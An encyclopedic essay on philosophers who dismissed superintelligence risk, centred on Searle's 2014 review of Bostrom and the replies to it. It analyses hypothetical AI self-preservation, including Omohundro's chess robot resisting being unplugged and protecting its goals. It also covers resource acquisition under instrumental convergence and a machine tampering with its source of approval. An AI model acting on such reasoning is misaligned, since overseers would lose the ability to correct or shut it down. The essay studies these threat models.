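# Philosophers who dismissed the risk of superintelligence, 2008–2015

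## The claims about superintelligence that the skeptics rejected

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task, whether or not it is conscious. By 2008, a few researchers had begun to argue that people might someday build one, and that it could do enormous harm without anyone intending it. Over the next seven years, several academic philosophers, along with some scientists and critics who argued philosophically, replied that people did not need to take this fear seriously. Some held that computers have no goals at all. Others considered the belief a kind of faith, thought the danger was remote or hyped, or saw no reason why intelligence would lead to a desire for power.

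The strength of the skeptics' objections depends on the claims they were answering. The original claims are more modest than the popular picture of malevolent robots, so an objection to that picture may not refute them.

### Good's explosion and Omohundro's chess robot

The oldest of the claims comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

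Writers who quote that conclusion usually omit the end of Good's sentence, a proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat restored it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1998, according to a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening sentence, because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

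Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't undermine his reasoning about design. The weak point in that reasoning is the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings enough extra design skill to produce the next. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as explicit premises so that readers could examine such steps. In this debate, the singularity is the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to design still better machines. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public with a 2005 book. Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the subject, as Chalmers noted with regret. People discussed it instead on Internet forums, in popular books and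 at privately organized workshops.

Whether an intelligence explosion is dangerous depends on what the machine does with its abilities, which Good left largely open. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) took up that question in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued against the natural assumption that a system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He described a set of "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

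The following month Omohundro presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess-playing robot as an example. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however it was built. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so the robot will rate any course of action that lets someone unplug it as very bad, and will act to prevent that. It has a similar reason to protect its goal. Omohundro described an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to burn them. Judged by the agent's original goal, the alteration is a disaster. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the robot also has a reason to get more of them, and nothing in its goal of playing chess counts against hurting people to do so.

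Much of the talk concerned a bolder claim about rationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove all the inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, for example, can drive in circles forever, burning fuel and never ending up better off by their own standards. Without such inconsistencies, the machine would behave like the ideal agent of economic theory, which ranks outcomes on a single numerical scale (a "utility function") and acts to get the highest expected score. This is the weaker part of the case because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom later objected, an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to spend resources removing them.

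The chess robot argument does not depend on the bolder claim. It requires only that a system has a goal, can foresee that someone may switch it off, and can act on what it foresees. A chess program that considers nothing beyond the board does not meet the second and third conditions, so the fact that the chess programs of 2008 let people close them was no objection to Omohundro, who was speaking of "sufficiently powerful" systems. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while switched off, then you should try to stay on. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while grown members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to shout at him. The nephew is right about the logic, but much of the philosophical resistance was to the premise that a machine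 has goals in any sense that would support the inference.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) turned Omohundro's claims into named theses. He separated the question of what a very intelligent machine might ultimately aim at from the question of what it would do to achieve that aim, which people tend to confuse. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, included both theses in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. They rely on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

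Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes", meaning that possible agents can differ in one without differing in the other. In principle, an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He gives the example of a machine, however intelligent, whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Being good at planning would not lead the machine to abandon that goal.

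Bostrom attached some caveats to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrowed an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

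Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at reaching goals, because that skill gives a system its power over the world, whether or not philosophers would call the system rational. A critic may feel, with some justification, that he wins by definition because he has left out wisdom and decency. An opponent of the thesis still has to show that planning skill itself, at some level, forces an agent towards some goals and away from others.

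Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, which require matter and energy that people also need. It would stop calculating if someone switched it off. The machine therefore has reasons to gather resources and protect itself that don't depend on a liking for wealth or a fear of death.

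Giving a machine a modest goal would not obviously make it safer. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to recheck that there were 32 and that each met the specification, as long as it did not have to give up anything it valued more.

This second thesis has more qualifications than the first, and critics have sometimes overlooked them. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has rivals of equal power or no easy way to gather resources. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. Software that can copy itself may not value the survival of any one copy. The thesis is about what is likely across many goals and situations, so imagining one inactive machine that wants nothing does not refute it. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge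 like hunger. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody thinks they have a drive to do it.

Neither thesis implies that machines will be malicious; the machine that calculates pi has no ill will toward anyone. Bostrom told Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, that he devised his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paperclips, to expose the mistake of picturing such machines as unusually clever human mathematicians. Neither thesis includes a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive, and neither requires it to be conscious. Bostrom said in *Science AMA Series*, a public question session in 2014, that he had no strong view on how consciousness and intelligence are connected.

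The orthogonality thesis is also limited to what is possible, and Bostrom said explicitly that it does not settle what would be easy to build. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect engineers to give their machines decent goals. Bostrom thought this optimism was unsafe, partly because a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which needs its own support.

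### The case for risk in five premises

*Superintelligence* (2014), as described on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, made the theses part of a larger argument. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas because people have cleverer brains. The fate of humans might come to depend on a machine in the same way. Gregor Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) reconstructed the argument in detail, with the conclusion that existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of human civilization, is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. A coarser and more cautious version is more useful for sorting objections because it lets readers see "just what opponents need to deny", which is the advantage Chalmers gave for writing out premises.

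1. People can build machines that greatly outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task.
2. Such machines may come within a time that matters to people deciding what to do today.
3. Their final goals need not be ours.
4. Most final goals would give such a machine reasons to keep control and gain resources.
5. Work done now could make a good outcome more likely.

The conclusion is that the risk deserves serious attention now, not that disaster is probable or near. The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, similarly credited Bostrom's book with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously today. Because the conclusion is so weak, it can hold even if there is considerable doubt about each premise. A skeptic who wants to dismiss the subject, rather than just lower the odds, has to show that at least one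 premise is very improbable.

Good's argument belongs under premise 1 because it describes how machines somewhat better than humans could lead to machines far better. The question of how much power such a machine would have also belongs there. Bostrom argued that a single project might get far enough ahead of all others to impose its goals on the world. Brundage, though sympathetic, reported that several researchers were not convinced that a project could gain such a lead so quickly. The orthogonality thesis supports premise 3 by denying that intelligence brings good values with it. Instrumental convergence supports premise 4. Premise 5 differs from the others because, if it is false, the danger may still be real, but there is no use in working on it yet.

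An argument addresses a thesis if the thesis is false or less probable when the argument is sound, and bypasses it if the thesis is just as probable either way. A proof that any sufficiently good planner must come to care about human welfare would address orthogonality. A proof that no one can ever build a superintelligence would bypass both theses, because they describe how possible agents would behave and do not imply that anyone will make one. That proof would still defeat the case for risk by refuting premise 1, so bypassing the theses is not in itself a fault.

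An objection misses its target when it challenges neither the theses nor the other premises. Brundage complained about a series of newspaper and magazine articles that tried to debunk the worry by pointing to the limitations of existing AI. Bostrom had already accepted that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but he argued that making them safe could be hard enough to justify starting early. The limitations would count against his argument only if they showed that such systems are impossible, or so distant that early work is wasted.

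The main dismissals came in this order:

- June 2008: *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an engineers' professional body, publishes a special issue on the singularity.
- 2012: the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devotes two issues to replies to Chalmers. Uziel Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, counted more than twenty commentaries, by supporters as well as skeptics; the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz are among the contributors.
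- 2012: the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* includes a chapter by the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors.
- October 2014: the philosopher John Searle reviews Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books*.
- January 2015: the website Edge publishes short essays by scientists, philosophers and others, the psychologist Steven Pinker among them, on its annual question, which that year is about machines that think.

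## Searle's argument that computers have no goals

Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it because it has a goal to protect. John Searle, who taught at Berkeley, denied that any computer has a goal. He made this objection on 9 October 2014 in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review in The New York Review of Books of Bostrom's book and *The 4th Revolution*, by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. Searle argued that both authors had neglected consciousness.

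Searle concluded that superintelligent computers are not going to rise up and kill us "all by themselves", because they have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage at length. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight, and ruled out only a machine that would do so because of its own beliefs and desires.

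### The steps of the argument

1. Some features of the world are observer-independent. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Other features, such as money and marriage, are observer-relative: they exist only because conscious beings treat things in a certain way.
2. Computation is observer-relative, except when a conscious person does it. A machine goes through a series of electrical states, which count as a computation only because someone can interpret them as one.
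3. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their form (syntax). Following such rules is not enough to give the symbols a meaning (semantics).
4. Running a program therefore does not give a machine beliefs, desires or motives. Real ones require consciousness, which computers lack.
5. So no computer can set out to destroy us for reasons of its own.

Searle called computation in machines "observer-relative" because he thought it would not exist without people to recognize it. He thought the same about ownership, but he did not consider either a matter of opinion. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he had written that facts about money and property are objective in the sense that they don't depend on anyone's preferences. A man who thinks he owns his neighbor's house, for example, is wrong.

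His example in the review is adding 2 and 2. When a person does the sum, the adding really happens in her mind. A pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people have arranged so that they can read the result as "4". *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes Searle as saying there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator. He also noted that the word "computer" originally applied to people who did calculations. In an earlier paper, Searle (2002) wrote that he and a digital computer could carry out the same algorithm for long division, though only he would do so consciously.

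Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief can be about the weather, for example, and a desire can be about lunch. A shopping list is also about lunch, but only because somebody wrote it with lunch in mind, so its intentionality is derived from its user, while the shopper's is original. Searle claims that all the intentionality in a computer is derived in this way. If a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, the desire belongs to the people who built and use the program.

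If Searle is right, Bostrom's two theses are as probable as before, because they describe agents that have goals, and Searle's point is that computers have none. He was attacking the assumption behind the third and fourth premises of the case for risk, that a superintelligent machine would have final goals at all. His argument also does not affect the first premise, which concerns how well a machine performs and not whether it is conscious.

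### The Chinese room and Deep Blue

Step 3 relies on a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He aimed it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story.

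Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He then receives a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he returns "answers". He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker. Yet he doesn't understand any of the Chinese, and doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

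The man in the room does what a computer does. If he can run the program without understanding Chinese, then understanding can't consist of running the program. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of Schank's software, because Searle let his opponents choose any program. He thought that a computer's understanding was "zero", rather than partial like his own understanding of German. He suggested that we say a thermostat "perceives" the temperature because our tools extend our purposes and we find it natural to describe them in terms of our own minds.

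Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, since he stipulated that the Chinese room's answers were perfect. As the mathematician Häggström pointed out in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Searle has also admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all of a brain's outward behavior. Because of that admission, many critics replied that the danger lies in what a machine does.

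IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Searle discussed Deep Blue in a 1999 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil. *Computers won't be reading Plato any time soon, Part 2*, a blog post about that review, summarizes his view that Deep Blue is unintelligent in the same way as a pocket calculator. It manipulates symbols without understanding chess. By the reasoning of the 2014 review, Kasparov wanted to win and knew that he was losing, whereas the machine went through electrical states that its builders could read as moves, without wanting anything or knowing that there was a game.

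Floridi has used Deep Blue to make an almost opposite point. Ivanković (2015) explains in *Filozofija informacijske revolucije* that Floridi counts the machine as an autonomous agent because it could change its own state without a direct prompt from outside. Its programmers deserve only indirect credit for the victory, since they could not explain in chess terms how it played. This appears to contradict Searle's "no autonomy, and no agency" because the two men were using different definitions. Floridi's agents must interact with their surroundings, act autonomously and adapt, but they need not be conscious. Searle would hardly have disputed the facts about the programmers, but he would have said that they have no bearing on whether the machine wanted anything.

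### What an artificial brain would need

Searle objected to the idea that a program is sufficient for thought, whatever it runs on. He did not believe that there is something magical about people or that only flesh can think, though he is easily misread that way. In 1980, he said that *only* a machine could think, since brains are machines. In Scientific American in 1990, he declined to rule out thinking machines made of silicon or vacuum tubes.

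In the 2014 review, he compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart. Engineers used computer models to design artificial hearts, but a computer model of a heart does not pump blood. The artificial heart does, and it turned out not to need muscle tissue. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce the brain's causal powers, including the power to produce consciousness, not just simulate them. Searle thought this might be possible with completely different materials. He wrote that nobody knows enough about the brain to say how much of its biochemistry is essential. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody in AI had ever taken the project seriously.

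The strongest version of the view allows that machines could have goals. It holds that real goals come from a physical process nobody understands, that no engineer is trying to reproduce that process, and that there is no reason to expect it to arise by accident in a machine built for something else. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, explained the view in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He wrote that nervous systems process information and control the body, and that they also generate consciousness, along with emotions such as desire. In his account, people have built machines that do the first job, sometimes better than a brain does, but have made no start on the second, so the most powerful computer in the world has no more desires than his table.

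Levine noticed that Searle had not directly addressed the main objection, that consciousness arises once information processing becomes complex enough. But he thought its proponents should have to defend it. A mouse can feel fear and desire and his MacBook can't, even though the MacBook is the one designed for advanced processing. This is evidence against the idea that more computing power alone is enough for consciousness, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the right *kind* of processing is enough, because a mouse's brain and a laptop are organized very differently.

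The heart comparison assumes Searle's view that having a goal requires the power to produce consciousness, and does not support it. Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication at the University of Illinois, asked in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror, or grow stronger with exercise. Those are causal powers of hearts too, but doctors call the device a heart because it duplicates the one power that matters for keeping a patient alive. To apply the comparison to brains, we would first need to know which of the brain's powers matter for having a goal.

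### The systems reply

Searle heard the best-known reply to the Chinese room at Berkeley and included it in the 1980 paper. According to this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system does understand it. By this reasoning, we shouldn't expect the man to understand what the room understands, just as we don't expect a single neuron to understand English.

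Searle answered that the man could memorize all the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that the system therefore wouldn't understand it either. He found the reply so implausible that he was a little embarrassed to answer it.

That inference is too quick, because a part of a person can have a property that the person lacks. A man's kidney may weigh 150 grams, for example, though the man does not. A defender of the reply can say that two sets of mental states now share one brain, and that the man has access to only one of them. If we ask questions about the hamburger in Chinese, we get sensible answers, but if we ask the man in English, he has no idea what the conversation was about. The situation is at least strange enough that his sincere "I don't understand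 Chinese" might not settle the matter.

Searle anticipated this version too, and his answer to it is better. The part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that supposedly speaks Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". Nothing connects its symbols to food, so the only reason to say that it understands is that it gives the right answers. Searle objected that the systems reply rests on the assumption that right answers are enough, which is the point in dispute.

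Searle was right that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But he needed to prove that it doesn't, and his thought experiment relies heavily on how absurd it seems that a man and some bits of paper could together understand a language. That intuition may be sound, or it may reflect how hard it is to picture a program with perhaps billions of steps, which no one could carry out by hand in a lifetime. Schank's program also had no contact with hamburgers except through words, so another reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle responded that he could sit inside the robot and shuffle the camera's symbols without learning what they meant, but this again leaves open whether the whole system could understand even if the man inside it doesn't.

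Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it does not establish step 4. The man in the room is conscious the whole time and still doesn't understand Chinese. The case shows, at most, that handling symbols is not enough for meaning. It doesn't show that consciousness would supply the missing meaning, or that a desire has to be conscious. Searle had a separate argument for that. He thought it made no sense to posit rule-following that could never, even in principle, become conscious. On this view, a sleeping woman still wants to pass her exam because she could become aware of wanting it. Many philosophers of mind and psychologists disagree. They take a desire to be a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not its owner could ever feel it.

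### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who argued with Searle for decades, held that a system has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do, and we would miss something by not treating it that way. He denied that there is any further fact about whether the system "really" has goals. Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. He distinguished this from predicting by physics, as we do with a falling stone, and from relying on a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven.

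Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Nobody, including its designers, can predict its next move by tracing currents through its circuits or reading its program. But a strong player can often predict it by assuming that the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will find the best move. So by Dennett's standard, Deep Blue really wanted to beat Kasparov, although it wanted very little else and was a much simpler case than a person.

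Searle's natural objection is that someone has to take the stance. If a machine has goals only because people find it useful to describe it that way, then its goals are observer-relative, as he had always said. The view also seems to attribute goals to too many things, since we can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case of a system with goals, which Searle took as a sign that the view was mistaken.

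But the charge of observer-relativity doesn't account for Dennett's point that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it works. A player who assumes that Deep Blue wants to lose its queen will make bad predictions and lose the game, and no agreement among observers could change that. Money is different, because banknotes would stop being money if everyone stopped treating them as money.

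Dennett also rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argued that human purposes are derived too, because they come from natural selection, which has no purposes of its own. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote of "artificial intentionality, and none the worse for that". He complained that Searle had no program of research, only "a set of home truths to defend".

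Their deeper disagreement was about consciousness. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) called Searle's view "highly idiosyncratic" because it gives consciousness a subjective kind of existence alongside everything else that science describes. If consciousness does exist in this way, predicting a machine's behavior leaves out the most important thing about minds. Otherwise, the chess player already has the only answer there is to Searle's question of whether Deep Blue really wanted to win. Philosophers have not settled this, so step 4, which Searle presents in his review as close to obvious, depends on one of the most contested claims in the philosophy of mind.

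### Whether observer-relativity proves too much

Searle thought his point about observer-relativity was more fundamental than the debate over which objects can run which programs. He had sometimes made the point in an extreme form, as in an exchange in The New York Review of Books where he said that molecules, solar systems and beer cans are all trivially computers, since we can interpret their states as steps in some computation. If he is right, we learn little about a laptop by calling it a computer.

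The usual answer is to tighten the definition by requiring that a computer's states cause one another in the right order, and that they would have done so for other inputs too. Preston notes in a conference paper on the argument that Searle allowed that such conditions might exclude the beer can. But Searle said they did not help with "the really deep problem", which is that nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one.

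Searle understated the importance of this concession. If causal conditions distinguish a laptop from a beer can, then something about the laptop, independent of any observer, makes it able to compute. People decide that a certain voltage stands for 2, but after that it's not up to them whether the calculator gives 4 or 5. Floridi made a similar point about food. Whether something is food depends partly on who is eating it, but sand is never food. So dividing features into "observer-relative" and "observer-independent" leaves out those that depend on both the observer and the object.

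Another objection comes from biology. In *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), an anonymous blog post, a software engineer argued that cells used the information in DNA long before anyone existed to interpret it. Searle could reply that there was only chemistry, and that "information" is our way of describing it. That reply is consistent, but it makes his claim much less interesting. If DNA can build a tiger without containing any information in Searle's sense, then we may learn little about what a machine can do from knowing that it does no real computation.

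In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Erden draws on Kant to defend Searle, arguing from the premise that applying any concept to an object requires an observer. This defense seems to undermine the distinction Searle started with, because the premise applies to "molecule" as well as "computation", and it's then unclear what is special about computers.

Searle had a good answer to the objection that his argument also rules out minds in brains, whose electrical and chemical states occur without anyone interpreting them as a computation. He held that a brain is conscious because of what its physical processes cause, whether or not anyone is watching, and not because it computes. But on Searle's own account, a computer's electrical states are also real and observer-independent, so they might cause consciousness too, even if computation is observer-relative. *Searle almost blows it* raises a version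 of this complaint, asking what the biochemistry of brains has to do with the claim that machines compute only because we say so.

Searle had said as much himself. Replying to the biologist John Maynard Smith in the exchange that mentioned beer cans, he explained that he had shown that running a program does not by itself guarantee a mind, not that "a computer can't be conscious". His 2014 conclusion that superintelligent computers would have no motivation at all is stronger. It requires the further premise that electronic hardware lacks whatever power brains have to produce minds. That premise may well be true, but whether it is true is a question about physics and biology, and Searle said in the same review that nobody knows enough about brains to answer it.

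A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Searle drew a conclusion about every possible computational system from a comparison between human thought and a spell-checker on a laptop. The objection is a little unfair, because the Chinese room argument applies to any program, however sophisticated, but it is a reasonable criticism of Searle's assumptions about hardware.

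Skeptics about superintelligence did not all accept Searle's argument, either. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, himself a skeptic, published an attempted refutation of the review's argument. Pietarinen then tried to refute Bringsjord in *What your computer still can't know*, arguing that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, cannot compute some information unless someone observes its output.

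### The exchange with Floridi

Floridi answered Searle in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". Searle had treated him as a believer in intelligent machines. Floridi replied that the technologies he had written about are ordinary artifacts, "no cleverer than a toaster", and that the pressing question is not whether digital systems can think or know, "for they cannot". In his view, these systems succeed largely because people have adapted the world to suit them. Floridi also dismissed superintelligence, though for his own reasons. According to Ivanković, he even shares Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics, in which computers handle only symbols while people handle meanings.

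The rest of the letter concerned Floridi's larger theory. His book described a fourth revolution in how people see themselves. In his account, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each made us see ourselves as less central, and Alan Turing, whose work founded computer science, had removed us from the center of the world of information. Searle had read Floridi as claiming that reality consists of information. Floridi replied that our conception of the world is informational, but that he did not know whether the world itself is.

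Searle's reply was strongest on this point. He quoted a sentence from Floridi's book, "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and asked whether Floridi now wished to deny it. He argued that it is trivial to say our *conception* of the world is informational, because a conception of the world gives information about it. He also challenged Floridi to show where Turing had said anything of the kind. But he did not respond to the example of food or mention the toaster. Floridi, one of his two targets, had agreed with him from the start that computers do not think.

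The philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) wrote in to praise the review. He thought it had exposed how an enormous amount of talk about information and computation confuses information that is really there with information that we project onto things. This fairly describes what Searle achieved against the slogan about reality and information. It is less clear that Bostrom confused the two, since his case doesn't rest on any theory of what information is.

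Searle and Floridi later appeared at the same conference. According to the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, both accepted there that conscious machines are possible in theory. Searle told the paper that he sometimes lectured to people at Google and told them they were talking nonsense.

### Whether Bostrom expected superintelligence soon

Searle introduced Bostrom's book as a warning of "the impending apocalypse". He summarized it as saying that we will "soon" have computers as intelligent as we are, followed by far more intelligent ones that are "quite likely to rise up and destroy us all".

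The word "soon" misstates Bostrom's view. His book cites a 2013 survey in which leading AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, assuming scientific progress continued without major disruption. Bostrom thought the researchers he surveyed had put too little probability on later dates. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that a 10% chance of still not having such machines by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. He also made fun of past forecasts, observing that the expected date had been receding by about a year every year since the 1940s.

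Searle may have confused a claim about when machines will reach the human level with a claim about how soon superintelligence would follow. Bostrom thought it likely that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence fairly quickly once machines had reached the human level. Someone can believe this and still think that human-level machines are a century away.

The error doesn't affect Searle's five steps, which would apply to a computer built in any year. His picture of machines rising up is a bigger problem. He argued that if we are worried about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, but Bostrom's machines do not need malice to be dangerous. Bostrom had mentioned Searle in a note to the book and declined to assume that a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he believed that it could, but he considered the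 question irrelevant to his argument.

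## Whether a machine needs real desires to be dangerous

Even if Searle was right that no computer will ever believe or want anything, it isn't obvious why that should reassure anyone, since a machine might do the same things with or without a mind. In the 2014 review, Searle asked, "Why isn't appropriate behavior enough?" He answered that it is enough for many purposes, such as flying airplanes, driving cars and winning at chess, where it doesn't matter whether the computer is conscious. He made an exception for the fear of a malicious superintelligence, because the malice would have to be real, and it couldn't be real without consciousness.

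Searle was right that malice requires a motive, but he gave no reason to think that large-scale destruction requires malice. If an autopilot needs no desires to fly a plane, it presumably needs none to fly into a mountain and kill the passengers.

Bostrom had tried to keep the question out of his book. He defined superintelligence in a way that was "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee), and he set intentionality aside for the same reason in a note on Searle. Searle accused him of neglecting the question, rather than arguing that he was wrong to set it aside. As MIRI pointed out, Searle mentioned neither passage.

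Chalmers had made a similar argument in 2010, explicitly addressing Searle's Chinese room. For the purposes of his argument, he defined intelligence as behavior and dispositions to behave, and behavior as the physical output of a system. He wrote that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Chalmers himself believes that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind, but his definition let him make the argument to people who disagree.

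You can't show that something is dangerous by stipulation, though. Searle's critics still had to explain how a system with no motives would come to do enormous harm, and they tried to.

### Behavior without malice

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Searle's review on 20 September 2014, before the cover date of the issue that carried it. Searle had written that anyone who wants to build an artificial brain must get the inner processes right, and that otherwise "the behavior that results is irrelevant". In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) argued that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behavior. This is slightly unfair to the sentence he quoted, which described a project to reproduce the mind. Behavior may well be a poor test of success in that project, but it is the right thing to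 examine when assessing who might get hurt.

Hibbard described several dangers that don't require a machine to hate anyone. He noted that self-driving cars already pose dangers, which is why Google had gone to such lengths to make its own safe. He expected much greater danger from computers that run the whole world economy and serve as companions to every human. He worried that a machine might modify the source of approval for its actions. A machine that got its approval from people, for example, could change the people instead of doing better work. He also mentioned Omohundro's drives, and thought that people competing with one another would be careless about these dangers.

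In January 2015, Rob Bensinger wrote MIRI's reply to Searle and to a blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He thought both men had pictured a film plot in which a machine becomes more and more human until it acquires pride or resentment and rebels. Bostrom's scenario needs only two abilities, both of which engineers have commercial reasons to improve. One is planning, which means working out sequences of actions and choosing those that rank highest in some ordering of outcomes. The other is building and testing models that predict what will happen. A machine good enough at both might treat people as resources or competition simply because its highest-ranked plans involved doing so. Bensinger compared such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

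Bensinger also quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said the concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". Russell argued that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a tiny gain on the *k* that count. For example, a program that schedules deliveries for speed alone would leave the drivers no time to sleep. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the best solution by the system's standard may be terrible by theirs.

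Bensinger's real-world example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million before tax in 2012 when defective code in its algorithms made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The code efficiently did what the programmers had written, which was not what they intended. This shows that software without motives can do expensive damage, which Searle would surely have granted. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's scenario, because the trading program did not make plans against the people who wanted to stop it.

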